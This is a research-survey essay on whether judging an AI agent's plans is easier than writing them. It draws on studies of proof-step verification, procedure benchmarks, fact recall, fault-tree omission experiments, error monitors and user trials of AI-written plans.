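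The comparison is an easy test, though. A model that approved every step would agree with the experts only on the steps it had got right, so its verification rate would equal its solve rate. To do better, it only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones. Suppose 58 of 100 steps are right. A model that approves all 58 and rejects five of the 42 wrong steps has a verification rate of 63 per cent, but it still approves 37 wrong steps.

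Balanced accuracy is a more informative measure. It averages the share of right steps a judge accepts and the share of wrong steps it rejects, so approving everything scores 50 per cent, as does guessing. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 models on all the solutions. GPT-5 did best, with 86.5 per cent, while the older GPT-4.1 scored 56.2 per cent and Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 54.3 per cent. The weaker models accepted nearly every step, including the wrong ones. The models' ranking as judges roughly followed their ability to solve hard problems, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that some ability to solve may be necessary for judging. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a principal may struggle to judge work in a field they don't know.

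Better solvers' mistakes were also harder to catch. All three models found errors more easily in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions than in those of the two stronger models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own work. In one solution, it proved that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as equal everywhere. A fairly strong open model from ByteDance accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

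GPT-5 did slightly better at judging whole solutions than single steps, with a balanced accuracy of 89.7 per cent. One likely reason is that a mistake makes the steps built on it wrong too, and a judge can reject the whole solution after catching any of them. Locating the first mistake was harder, and GPT-5 scored 70.6 per cent when asked for it directly. Strong judges were more reliable when Pandit and colleagues asked for a verdict on every step and took the first one marked wrong, which raised GPT-5's score to 76.7 per cent.

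### Finding the wrong step in an everyday procedure

A proof step only has to follow from the previous ones, but a step in a practical plan also depends on how the world works. According to the history in *STEPBENCH* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026), models in experiments from 2023 and 2024 tended to make their own plans for formal puzzles worse when they criticised them. GPT-5's results on proofs show that later models can check individual steps much better, although proofs are a different task. Rahmani and colleagues tested newer models on practical procedures.

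The researchers took 6,885 procedures, with a median of four steps, from the how-to website wikiHow. Experts had co-written 96 per cent of the source articles. For the judging task, the researchers replaced one step with a similar one from another procedure in the same category, and the model had to identify the wrong step. In a separate task, the model had to write the whole procedure given only the goal. A small language model trained to check these procedures compared each one with the original and rejected it if it had a fault serious enough to prevent success. For example, it rejected a recipe for cake flour that called for repeated sifting but never added the cornstarch.

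The researchers also shuffled the steps and asked for the original order. These are the results for six of the 14 model configurations they tested:

| Model | Wrote a valid plan (%) | Found the wrong step (%) | Restored the exact order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.1 | 66.5 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 71.1 | 58.7 |
| Command A Reasoning | 82.0 | 60.5 | 51.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.5 | 57.4 | 47.1 |
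| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.6 | 48.0 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 11.2 | 49.7 | 38.0 |

Of the 14 configurations, all but Qwen3 4B wrote valid plans more often than they found the wrong step. On these figures, writing a plan looks easier than judging one.

But the two scores measure success differently. A model could write any plan that worked, and the grader accepted harmless differences from the original, but a model looking for the wrong step had to name one particular step. The grader was also imperfect, agreeing with the majority of human annotators on 82.5 per cent of a sample of plans. Some of the source procedures may have had faults too, since annotators judged only 81.5 per cent of a sample to be correct, and a model that pointed to such a fault would have been marked wrong. The order scores are stricter still, because some steps can be done in either order.

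Models may also have written some plans partly from memory. Rahmani and colleagues repeated the tests on 214 procedures that wikiHow published in 2026. After they adjusted for subject and length, the share of valid plans fell by an average of 16.2 percentage points, while the share of wrong steps that models caught fell by only 0.6 points. They caution that the two sets differ in other ways, so memory isn't the only possible explanation.

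The judging task was in one respect easier than approving a real plan, because the model was told that exactly one step was wrong, whereas a principal doesn't know whether there is a flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 66.5 per cent is therefore modest, though it can't be compared directly with its 92.1 per cent for writing.

Models that wrote better plans were usually better at finding wrong steps, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But a later version of Qwen3 4B wrote valid plans 57.3 per cent of the time, compared with 11.2 per cent for the original, and found the wrong step only about as often as the original did, at 49.9 per cent. So a model's success at writing plans does not reliably predict how well it judges them.

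### Judging facts

Checking a step often depends on knowing a fact, such as whether a service can export its bookings. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how language models learn to produce and judge facts. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, so that none could have appeared in the models' earlier training data. They then trained eight open models on sentences that stated the facts in different ways. Throughout training, they tested whether the models could supply each answer and judge proposed answers.

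All eight models learned to judge the invented facts before they could produce them. For part of the training, some could judge well above chance while producing almost no correct answers. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while the ability to judge them declined more slowly. The models could judge facts they had already learned but couldn't produce, much as a person can recognise a name without being able to recall it.

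Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models on real facts from 2002 to 2024: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning lottery numbers. The first two columns of figures below are their averages across the three subjects. The last column, calculated for comparison, is the score a model would get if it correctly judged every fact it could produce and guessed the rest, with half the guesses right.

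| Model | Produced the answer (%) | Judged correctly (%) | Expected with guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45 | 73 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30 | 63 | 65 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0 | 39 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 83 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 82 | 81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 67 | 68 |

Every model scores higher at judging than at producing, but guessing could account for nearly all of the difference in these averages. A guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question but almost never on an exact share price. GPT-5.4 nano has the widest gap in the table, at 39 points, even though it judged worse than chance.

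The advantage of judging varied, and appeared mainly on facts the models had partly learned. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time. It accepted 80 per cent of correct scores and rejected 88 per cent of altered ones, an average of 84 per cent. Guessing on the games it couldn't answer would have given an average of 75 per cent. Lottery results from most years were too obscure for the models to recall or judge well, and recent share prices were so well covered that the models did both well.

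The advantage reversed when a fact changed. Davidson and colleagues trained models on an invented fact, then on sentences that gave a new answer. The models switched to the new answer when asked the question, but accepted both the new answer and the old one when asked to judge. The training sentences did not include a statement that the old answer was now wrong.

The commercial models showed a weaker form of this with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. Davidson and colleagues asked the models whether a song had held a certain rank in a certain week. If the song had held that rank in a nearby week, the odds that a model would correctly reject the claim were roughly 40 per cent lower than for a random song from the top ten. A judge of plans could make the same mistake by approving a step that relies on a feature the software no longer offers. Davidson and colleagues also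 point to *The Generative AI Paradox*, earlier work by Peter West and others, which found models that were better at producing than at judging on other kinds of task.

More reasoning didn't help the models reject false factual statements. When Davidson and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium, it accepted more correct statements (90 per cent instead of 82) but rejected slightly fewer false ones (61 per cent instead of 64). GPT-5.4 mini became much more likely to accept statements, and its rejections of false ones fell from 54 to 43 per cent. More reasoning did help with proofs. Pandit and colleagues found that it improved gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from 61 to 75 on a score that rewards both accepting right steps and rejecting wrong ones.

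A plausible explanation is that a model can work out whether a step in a proof follows from the previous ones, but can't work out a basketball score it never learned. Plans contain steps of both kinds. A clinic owner who reads a plan carefully can work out that an import needs an export file, but not what the old service does with past records when a customer cancels.

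## Noticing missing steps and parts that do not fit together

A judge can check every step of a plan correctly and still approve a bad plan, because some faults don't lie in any single step. An omission leaves the judge no step to inspect, and an interaction flaw arises between steps that each look right alone. The clinic's plan has both faults. No step carries over the late bookings, and two reasonable steps combine to send patients duplicate reminders.

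To notice an omission, a judge needs some idea of what a complete plan would contain, and forming that idea is much of the work of writing one. Suppose a teacher asks an agent to plan a school trip abroad. The agent's plan correctly covers flights, a hotel, museum tickets and a letter to parents, but omits the visas that some pupils need. To notice this, the teacher has to ask what a trip abroad requires, without any prompt from the plan.

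The teacher still avoids part of the writer's work, because they can notice that visas are missing without knowing how to apply for one or how long an application takes. A judge looking for omissions needs to know what the result depends on, while a writer must also know how to achieve each part.

It is also hard to know when to stop looking for missing steps. Checking the steps in a ten-step plan ends after ten checks, but a judge looking for omissions stops when nothing more comes to mind. That may happen sooner to someone who knows less, so a beginner can finish quickly and feel sure that the plan is complete.

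### A car that won't start

In *Fault Trees*, the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) measured how poorly people allow for missing parts of a decomposition. They used a fault tree of the reasons why a car fails to start. A fault tree sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches, and engineers use such trees to estimate risks. The full tree had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh category for all other problems.

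The same three psychologists published the instructions and results again in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). They divided college students into three groups. One group saw the full tree, another saw it without the starting, ignition and mischief branches (the "no-ignition tree" below), and the last saw it without the battery, fuel and engine branches (the "no-battery tree"). Each student imagined 100 trips that a starting failure had delayed by at least a minute, and estimated how many of the delays each category had caused. In the instructions, the psychologists warned that the major categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

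Students who fully allowed for the missing branches would have moved those branches' share of the failures to "all other problems". These are the average estimates, out of 100 failures:

| Category | Full tree (93 students) | No-ignition tree (29 students) | No-battery tree (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | Not shown |
| Starting system | 19.5 | Not shown | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | Not shown |
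| Ignition system | 14.4 | Not shown | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | Not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1 | Not shown | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| "All other problems" with full allowance for missing branches | – | 46.8 | 61.1 |

Students with the full tree attributed 39 failures in 100 to the branches that the no-ignition tree lacked. Students with the no-ignition tree put only 6.2 more failures in 100 under "all other problems" than students with the full tree did, which is 16 per cent of those 39. They spread the rest over the branches they could see. Students with the no-battery tree put 28 per cent of the share missing from their tree under "all other problems".

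These students had an easier job than someone who approves a plan, because they only had to allow for a missing branch without naming it, and the answer sheet had a line for this. An agent's plan seldom ends with a line for "all other steps", so the principal gets even less of a reminder.

The experiment compared students' estimates with those of other students, not with repair records. The results therefore show that people who probably knew much the same about cars gave very different answers depending on which branches they saw, but not that the students were wrong about cars.

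A follow-up study replicated this result and also found that people who saw a reduced tree judged starting failures from all causes combined to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did. If the same happens with plans, leaving out a risky part will make a plan look safer. A principal who compares a thorough plan with a careless one could then prefer the careless one because it brings fewer problems to mind. Slovic and colleagues describe a similar effect in public debates about nuclear power. An engineer who lists every way buried waste could leak, to show how improbable each one is, may leave the audience more worried than before.

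### The same test with car mechanics

The psychologists repeated the experiment with professional car mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. Thirteen mechanics saw the full tree, and sixteen saw the no-ignition tree. Judging by the estimates from the full tree, the second group should have put 44.1 failures in 100 under "all other problems", but they put 21.5 there.

Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people were, but their figures could also mean that the mechanics did somewhat better. The mechanics' estimate for "all other problems" was 15.5 points higher with the no-ignition tree than with the full one, which makes up 41 per cent of the missing share. Students who saw the same tree made up 16 per cent. The groups of mechanics were small, so some of this difference may be chance. However, *Ease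 of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study comparing experts with laymen, also reports that people with more domain knowledge were more accurate and less biased by a reduced tree, though they still didn't adjust completely.

Domain expertise therefore seems to help a judge allow for omissions, but not enough to make the judge reliable. Any of these mechanics could surely have named ignition trouble as a reason cars don't start, yet as a group they accounted for less than half of the missing share when the tree didn't list it. A judge has to know about a missing part and also think of it while reading the plan.

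### Three explanations and their remedies

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate "all other problems": availability, ambiguity and credibility. They varied the credibility of the tree's cover story. Separately, they observed how people came up with causes of a fault, to isolate the role of availability.

Availability means how easily examples come to mind. If it is the cause, people overlook ignition trouble because nothing on the page reminds them of it. If the cause is ambiguity in the labels, someone might count a faulty starter motor as a battery problem when the tree has no branch for the starting system, which puts the failure under a visible branch instead of "all other problems". If the cause is credibility, readers may assume that whoever drew the tree was competent and included everything important.

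In the original experiments, Fischhoff and his co-authors varied the amount of detail under each branch and found that it made little difference. When a branch was only named, people judged that it caused about as much trouble as when it was described in full. This fits the availability explanation, because a single word was enough to remind people of what they already knew.

When the tree split one set of problems into two branches, people judged that those problems caused about 30 per cent more failures. Forgetting can't fully explain this, since the same problems were on the page in both versions. People seem to take the number of branches as a guide to how much each part matters. An agent could therefore make a plan look thorough by splitting routine work into many lines, even without intending to mislead.

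Credibility is also a plausible explanation, because the instructions introduced the branches as "major deficiencies". A student who saw three of them could reasonably infer that the rest were minor. A principal who reads an agent's plan may well make the same inference. That is sensible if the agent usually includes the main steps, but it assumes that this plan includes them, which is what the principal is supposed to judge.

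Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If availability is the cause, a list of headings should help. If the labels are ambiguous, the writer of the plan should state what each part excludes. For example, "migrate the data" could specify whether it includes records created during the migration. If readers trust the author too much, warning them that the plan may be incomplete might help. But the students had received such a warning and still left out most of the missing share, so a general warning is probably not enough.

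### Models that watch someone make coffee

AI systems might notice what people overlook. *HelpMeOut* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on household tasks being carried out by a simulated person, rather than on plans. The errors imitate those of people with cognitive impairments. In one episode, a person making instant coffee never stirs it and uses a fork to add sugar.

After each action, a monitoring system has to estimate the probability that an error has just occurred and classify the error. It receives the name of the task, a description of the scene and a list of the actions so far, but not the requirements of the task, so it has to infer, for example, that coffee needs stirring. The benchmark has 20,000 episodes based on 50 kinds of task, and 12,000 of them contain errors. Omissions are the most common of the nine types of error, accounting for 5,346 of 12,746 cases.

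The fork is a visible error as soon as the person uses it, but the missing stir becomes visible only when the person declares the task finished, because until then they could still pick up a spoon. Wang and colleagues therefore count an omission as observable only at the end. A plan is easier to check for omissions in this respect, because the agent has finished writing it by the time the principal reads it.

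The best of the trained monitors had 17,478 episodes to learn from. These are its results on five of the nine types of error in the 500 test episodes:

| Type of error | Test episodes | Alarm at the right step (%) | No alarm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a storage place the task never uses | 23 | 83 | 4 |
| Doing steps in the wrong order | 38 | 74 | 26 |
| Omitting a part of the task | 137 | 58 | 41 |
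| Using the wrong object | 30 | 0 | 87 |
| Using the wrong tool | 9 | 0 | 89 |

The monitor missed omissions more often than ordering errors, but it did far worse on wrong objects and tools, even though these appear in the list of actions. Omissions are therefore not always the hardest faults to find. A judge can overlook a visible error if it doesn't know what the task calls for. The monitor also raised false alarms in 12 per cent of the correct episodes.

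Another program in the test had a formal statement of what each task should achieve. When the person declared the task finished, the program compared the result with that statement and confirmed omissions with no false alarms. It only had to look up what was missing, as in the checks on plans with a complete formal description.

The same program did poorly while tasks were still under way. It planned each task itself, tracked the person's progress against that plan, and made a new plan whenever the person departed from it. If the new plan was longer, it raised an alarm. People can do a task properly without taking the shortest route, so the program raised alarms in 62 per cent of the correct episodes.

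A list of required results is therefore more useful for finding omissions than an alternative plan, and it is usually less work to write. The teacher planning the school trip could write "every pupil can legally enter the country" without deciding how to arrange it.

Wang and colleagues also tested 13 configurations of general language models on 60 episodes. With reasoning switched on, the larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave their first alarm at the right step in 42 to 50 per cent of the faulty episodes, but they also raised alarms in 30 to 77 per cent of the correct ones. Human annotators, who knew the types of error to look for, found the right step in 73 per cent of the faulty episodes and raised false alarms in 17 per cent of the correct ones. These figures cover only errors that were visible before the end of a task, so they don't measure how well language models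 notice omissions. A model that objects to half of all sound plans is hard to use as a critic, because a principal without expertise has to decide which objections to believe.

### Faults between the parts

An interaction flaw can involve any combination of steps. A plan of six steps has 15 pairs, and a plan of 20 steps has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Nobody checks them all, but an expert knows what each step uses and disturbs, so they look at the few combinations that might matter. A judge without that knowledge can read the steps just as carefully and not know which ones to compare.

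A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama shows how hard it can be to see such a flaw. The reactor had five emergency core cooling systems. Slovic and colleagues recount that the electrical cables controlling the safety systems were too close together, and a single fire damaged all five. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when systems that should back each other up all fail from the same cause.

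Invented figures show how much this matters. If each of five cooling systems fails on one occasion in 100, independently of the others, all five fail together on one occasion in 10 billion. If a fire that disables all five breaks out on one occasion in 10,000, they fail together about a million times as often. Testing each system separately would not reveal this. A judge would have to ask what the five systems share and check where their cables run.

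The DC-10 airliner had a similar flaw. Its designers hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems, and the aircraft failed in several early flights. A cargo compartment specialist and a controls specialist could each have approved their own part of the design.

Sometimes the missing part of the interaction is how people will respond. Dams and levees make floods rarer, but they also give people a false sense of security, so more of them build on the flood plain. An engineer who checked only whether a levee would hold would miss this. Suppose a flood used to come every ten years and cause $20 million of damage, or $2 million a year on average. After the town builds a levee, floods come every 50 years, but each causes $200 million of damage because there are more houses, so the average rises to $4 million a year. These figures are invented,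 but Slovic and colleagues report that the average yearly loss did become larger than before the dams.

Experts missed the flaws in all three cases, so the cases are hard to use as evidence about judging and writing. They don't show that someone who knows enough to write a plan will also see how its parts interact. Experts may still do better than others on average, but a principal can't assume that a plan has no interaction flaws just because a specialist wrote or approved it.

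A judge can reduce the work by listing what each step uses and changes, and comparing only the steps that have something in common. This would catch the clinic's double reminders, since both booking services send messages to patients. It would catch the Browns Ferry flaw only if the list included the cable routes.

### Two designs for one index

Two plans can both work and still differ greatly in how well their parts fit together. The computer scientist David Parnas made this point in 1972 by comparing two designs for a small indexing program. The program takes a list of titles and makes every rotated version of each title by moving the first word to the end, again and again. It then prints all the versions in alphabetical order. From the titles "Winter Road Repair" and "Repair of Clocks", it would produce this index:

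- Clocks Repair of
- of Clocks Repair
- Repair of Clocks
- Repair Winter Road
- Road Repair Winter
- Winter Road Repair

A reader who looks under "Repair" finds both titles next to each other. A team building the program divides it into modules, parts that different people can write separately.

One way to divide the program, which can be called the workflow design, follows the order of the work. An input module reads the titles into memory, a shift module records where each rotated version begins, a sort module puts the versions in order, and an output module prints them. All four work directly on the same data in memory, so the author of each has to know exactly how the program stores it.

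The other way, the hidden-decision design, keeps a decision inside each module so that the other modules don't depend on it. Only the storage module depends on how the program stores the titles, and the other modules call it to get what they need, such as the third word of title 12. Only the shift module depends on how the program keeps the rotated versions, and only the sort module depends on how and when the program sorts them. Both designs also need a short control module to start the others.

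Both programs print the same index. A judge could test every module, run each program on a thousand titles and find no difference in the results. The workflow design may even look better, because its parts match the steps that anyone would describe when explaining the job. The difference appears when somebody has to change the program:

| Later change | Modules to rewrite in the workflow design | Modules to rewrite in the hidden-decision design |
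|---|---|---|
| Titles arrive in a new file format | Input | Input |
| The titles no longer fit in memory and have to stay on disk | Input, shift, sort, output | Storage |
| The program has to store the text in compressed form | Input, shift, sort, output | Storage |
| The program saves each rotated version in full, not just its starting point | Shift, sort, output | Shift |
| The program puts entries in order only as it prints them | Sort, output | Sort |

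If all five changes happen, the team has to rewrite modules 14 times in the workflow design and five times in the hidden-decision design. If only the file format changes, the two designs are equally good. For a program that will run only once, the workflow design may be the better choice, since it is simpler to write and its modules don't spend time calling each other for data.

To tell which design is better, a judge therefore has to examine the designs, foresee which changes are likely, and work out which modules each change would affect. A librarian may know that the collection will grow tenfold, and a programmer may know that the titles would then no longer fit in memory. To a judge who knows neither, the two plans look equally good. Asking the agent "What would we have to rewrite if we had ten times as many titles?" would expose the difference, but only a judge who has thought of growth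 will ask it.

### Omissions that others have met before

Many tasks are so familiar that a judge can see what is missing without having to imagine the complete plan from scratch. Almost anyone who has made instant coffee would notice that a plan for making it leaves out the hot water. For many office and household jobs, a principal may likewise be able to find most omissions by comparing the plan with past experience.

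For less familiar tasks, a standard checklist can make up for the principal's lack of experience. The teacher could find the missing visas with a list of headings from a school that organises trips every year. The fault-tree results suggest that such a list can be short, because naming a branch worked about as well as describing it in detail. But a heading only helps readers who know what it covers. The students already knew that cars have ignition systems. A shopkeeper who read the heading "database integrity" might not think of any of the problems it would suggest to an engineer.

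Checklists can also cover interaction flaws once somebody has discovered them. After the Browns Ferry fire, an inspector with no special insight could ask whether the cables of backup systems run close together. A software buyer who has never heard of modules can ask what happens if the data grows tenfold.

A judge can also learn from the record of similar projects that a plan may be incomplete, without learning what is missing. Slovic and colleagues point out that about one new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir was first filled, yet engineers typically didn't calculate a probability of failure. The engineers of the Teton Dam, which collapsed in 1976, were certain they had solved the many serious problems that arose during construction. A principal who knows how often similar projects fail has reason to doubt a plan that seems complete, and can insist on a trial run or a way to undo the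 work.

Checklists help least with new kinds of task and unusual combinations of familiar parts. A general checklist for changing software might include the question "Have you transferred all the data?" The clinic owner would answer yes, because the plan includes an export and an import, and still miss the bookings made after the export. A more specific question, such as "Can anyone add data after the export?", would expose the omission, but whoever wrote it must have met the problem before. The owner also has to recognise that the clinic's move is the kind of task the checklist covers.

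## What happens when people are asked to approve an AI's plan

Researchers have run three experiments in which people judged plans for tasks that an AI system helped with. In one, participants said whether they trusted an agent's plan. In another, they chose the more helpful of two plans, and in the third, they reviewed plans that contained planted errors. None set out to compare people who knew the field with people who didn't, so the experiments show how well people judge plans but not how much expertise would help.

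### Six everyday tasks

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 online participants an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to use for six tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights. For each task, the assistant wrote a plan with numbered steps and then carried it out in a simulation, turning each main step into one action.

There were four groups of 60 to 64 participants. One group could edit the plan before the assistant started, one could correct the assistant's actions as it went along, one could do both, and one could do neither. Everyone was asked whether they trusted that carrying out the plan could give a correct outcome.

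The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5 and used the ratings to define "calibrated trust":

calibrated trust = 1 if the participant trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted a plan rated below 5, and 0 otherwise.

A group's average is therefore the share of its members whose trust matched the rating. The assistant's original plans were flawed for three tasks and flawless for the other three. Calibrated trust in the four groups ranged from 0.75 to 0.97 for the flawless plans, but only from 0.03 to 0.27 for the flawed ones.

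Someone who trusts every plan scores 1 on all the flawless ones, so the high scores don't show that people were good at recognising sound plans. The results are clearest for the group that could not change anything. In this table, the share who trusted each plan is calculated from that group's calibrated-trust score.

| Task | Rating of the plan (out of 5) | Trusted the plan (%) | Correct result (%) |
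|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89 | 0 |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79 | 78 |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 90 | 44 |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94 | 95 |
| Book flights | 5 | 87 | 98 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81 | 6 |

On average, 86 per cent of this group trusted a flawed plan and 87 per cent trusted a flawless one. A principal would learn almost nothing from approval by people like this. If 75 of an agent's 100 plans were sound, a judge with these rates would approve about 65 of the sound plans and 22 of the flawed ones. About 75 per cent of the approved plans would be sound, the same share as before review.

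The participants had little reason to read carefully, though. They earned a bonus of five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result, but nothing for correctly answering the question about trust. Those who could neither edit the plan nor correct the assistant's actions could not affect their bonus. The currency exchange and the credit card payment also involved no real money. Someone whose own savings depended on the plan might read it more carefully.

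### Flaws that a banker would miss

In the currency task, the participant wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 US dollars. The plan put both transactions under one main step. Because the assistant turned each main step into a single action, it bought the euros but never sold the dollars. Even an expert in foreign exchange could have missed this flaw, because spotting it required knowing how the assistant worked.

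The other two flawed plans had similar problems. The credit card plan had no step for looking up the full card number, although the participant had supplied only the last five digits. The repair plan ended with notifying the user, which the assistant had no action for. In the run that He and colleagues reproduce, the assistant submitted the repair request a second time instead. Telling the customer the reservation number looks like a sensible last step to someone who doesn't know which actions are available.

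The experiment is therefore weak evidence about domain expertise. It tested whether people could apply some technical rules about an unfamiliar assistant to a plan that read well. Principals do face this problem, since any agent has tools and limits they may not know about, but knowing the task's field doesn't solve it.

The definition of calibrated trust also makes the participants look worse than they were, because they were asked about the outcome but scored against the researchers' rating of the plan. The credit card plan was flawed, but it led to a correct result 78 per cent of the time in the group that could change nothing. Someone who trusted it was usually right about the outcome but still counted as miscalibrated. The reverse happened with the trip to Japan. The plan was flawless, but approving it didn't help much because the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match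 the request, and only 6 per cent of the results were correct.

The currency exchange remains the most damaging case, because the plan never worked in this group and 89 per cent trusted it. After the assistant had finished, 48 per cent of the same people distrusted the result, up from the 11 per cent who had distrusted the plan. Seeing what the assistant did helped many of them notice that something was wrong. Yet about half still trusted a result that was missing one of the two transactions, and nobody could go back and change the plan.

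### Editing a plan can make it worse

The 121 participants who could edit plans had more help. They completed a tutorial that explained the rule about one action per main step, and a button in the editor showed them the assistant's available actions. Of these participants, 104 changed at least one plan.

Participants' edits improved the currency plan, the worst of the six, but only from an average score of 2.0 to 2.3 or 2.4, depending on the group. Splitting the main step in two would have fixed the plan, and the editor had a button for splitting steps. Both transactions went through for only 10 to 13 per cent of the participants who could edit. The edits slightly worsened the credit card and repair plans, and they lowered the scores of the flawless plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8.

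The damage also affected the results. The assistant set the alarms correctly 95 per cent of the time when it planned and acted alone, and 75 per cent of the time when people could edit its plan but not correct its actions. Across all six tasks, the four groups averaged between 47 and 56 per cent correct results, and the differences were not statistically significant.

Editing combines judging with producing. Someone who wrongly distrusts a sound plan loses some time by sending it back, but may replace it with a bad one by rewriting it. This is a reason for principals with little expertise to ask the agent about a doubtful step before changing it. The participants who could edit plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and they felt less confident about the plans. One participant found planning "really challenging" and mostly kept the original plans because "they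 looked fine".

He and his colleagues also asked participants how much experience they had with language models and with automatic assistants. More experienced people trusted the assistant more, but they weren't better at judging its plans. The correlation between experience with language models and calibrated trust in the plans was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. People with more experience of automatic assistants tended to be slightly worse at judging the assistant's results (a correlation of −0.20).

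These correlations are weak evidence that experience makes no difference to judging plans. Because nearly everyone trusted nearly every plan, most people were right about three tasks and wrong about the other three. The standard deviation of the average score was only 0.13, less than one task in six, so there was little variation for experience to explain. He and colleagues didn't measure domain expertise, and their flawed plans would hardly have tested it.

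### Choosing the more helpful of two plans

Many products and training methods have people pick which of two answers they prefer, on the assumption that people prefer what helps them. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with plans. In the study, 126 people worked through 150 maths problems and 150 trivia questions that each took several steps to answer. For each question, one of four language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Qwen-2 72B or Llama 3 405B) wrote two different plans that did not give away the answer.

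Participants who compared the plans said which would help them answer faster and more accurately. The software then gave them one of the two at random, regardless of their choice. They followed it one step at a time with a calculator or a web search, and had three minutes to reach the answer. The experiment produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan.

Nobody could try both plans for the same question, because they would already know the answer the second time. A plan might therefore look good just because stronger participants happened to receive it. To correct for this, Balepur and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of test items together. In simplified form, the chance of a correct answer is

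P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β))),

where θ is the participant's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and γ is how sharply the item separates strong participants from weak ones. With γ = 1, a participant whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of being right, and one whose skill is a point higher has a 73 per cent chance. A related equation does the same for the time that correct answers took. Of the two plans for a question, the one with the lower β counts as more helpful.

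The researchers then tested how well various signals predicted which plan was more helpful. These included the participants' preferences, GPT-4o's judgements and the scores from six reward models, which developers train to score answers much as people would. The researchers also had a GPT-4o agent carry out the plans. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and ties count as half right.

| Predictor | Maths (%) | Trivia (%) |
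|---|---|---|
| Preference of most participants | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Preference of GPT-4o | 58.7 | 56.3 |
| Six reward models | 51.3–60.0 | 50.7–53.3 |
| Success of the GPT-4o agent with each plan | 57.3 | 62.7 |

No signal reached 63 per cent. With 150 pairs of plans, 95 out of 100 people tossing a coin would score between about 42 and 58 per cent, so chance could explain how well the participants' preferences scored.

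Measurement noise may explain some of the failure. On average, only eight or nine people carried out each plan, so if two plans were about equally good, luck could decide which one came out as more helpful, and no judge could have predicted that. But another comparison doesn't depend on deciding which plan was better. The software assigned plans at random, so some people received the plan they had preferred and others the one they had rejected. Both groups were about equally fast and accurate. People were therefore no better at picking the plan that suited them individually, so personal taste doesn't explain the result.

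### When most people preferred the less helpful plan

Participants preferred the less helpful plan for 129 of the 300 questions. (Their overall accuracy implies that they preferred the more helpful one for 152 and tied on 19.) Balepur and colleagues read all 129 cases and found several recurring reasons.

Sometimes a plan had a problem that was hard to foresee. One question asked for the country of origin of the sport that the Auckland Aces play. Participants preferred a plan that looked this up in one search, but when someone tried it, the search engine returned an irrelevant page. The other plan used two smaller searches, and everyone who followed it got the right answer. Participants would have needed to know how that search engine handled long queries to predict this result.

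In other cases, attractive wording misled people. For a question about the film director Andrew Stanton's notable works, one plan was to find his "major films" and the other was to find his "biggest box office hit". Participants preferred the second wording, but it led five of them to a page about the film *John Carter*. Everyone who followed the first plan answered correctly, compared with two thirds of those who followed the second.

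Participants also favoured familiar methods. One problem described a basketball player who scored 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-point shots per game, and asked how many three-point shots she averaged per game. Most people preferred the plan that started with the totals. It subtracted 60 points for free throws and 150 for two-point shots, which left 135 points, or 45 three-point shots, and then divided by 15 games to get three. The other plan divided 345 by 15 to get 23 points per game, then subtracted 4 and 10 to leave nine points, or three shots. Both plans are correct, but only 30 per cent of people got the right answer using the totals, while everyone did using the per-game figures. The smaller numbers probably made mistakes less likely.

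In one case, participants failed to spot an error. Everyone who compared two maths plans chose the one that looked neatly structured but led to a wrong answer. The other plan was correct but ended with an unnecessary instruction to round the result.

Such errors were rare. Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans, half by people and half by the agent, and found that most of the steps were correct but that whoever followed them had made a mistake. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether people could choose between two usable plans, and people who do that poorly may still be able to reject a plan that is bound to fail. The researchers used clearly incorrect plans as attention checks and excluded seven people who failed those or similar checks.

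People tended to prefer plans with fewer steps. For trivia this was reasonable, because shorter plans did help more. People also preferred trivia plans that repeated words from the question, but this repetition made no measurable difference to how helpful the plans were.

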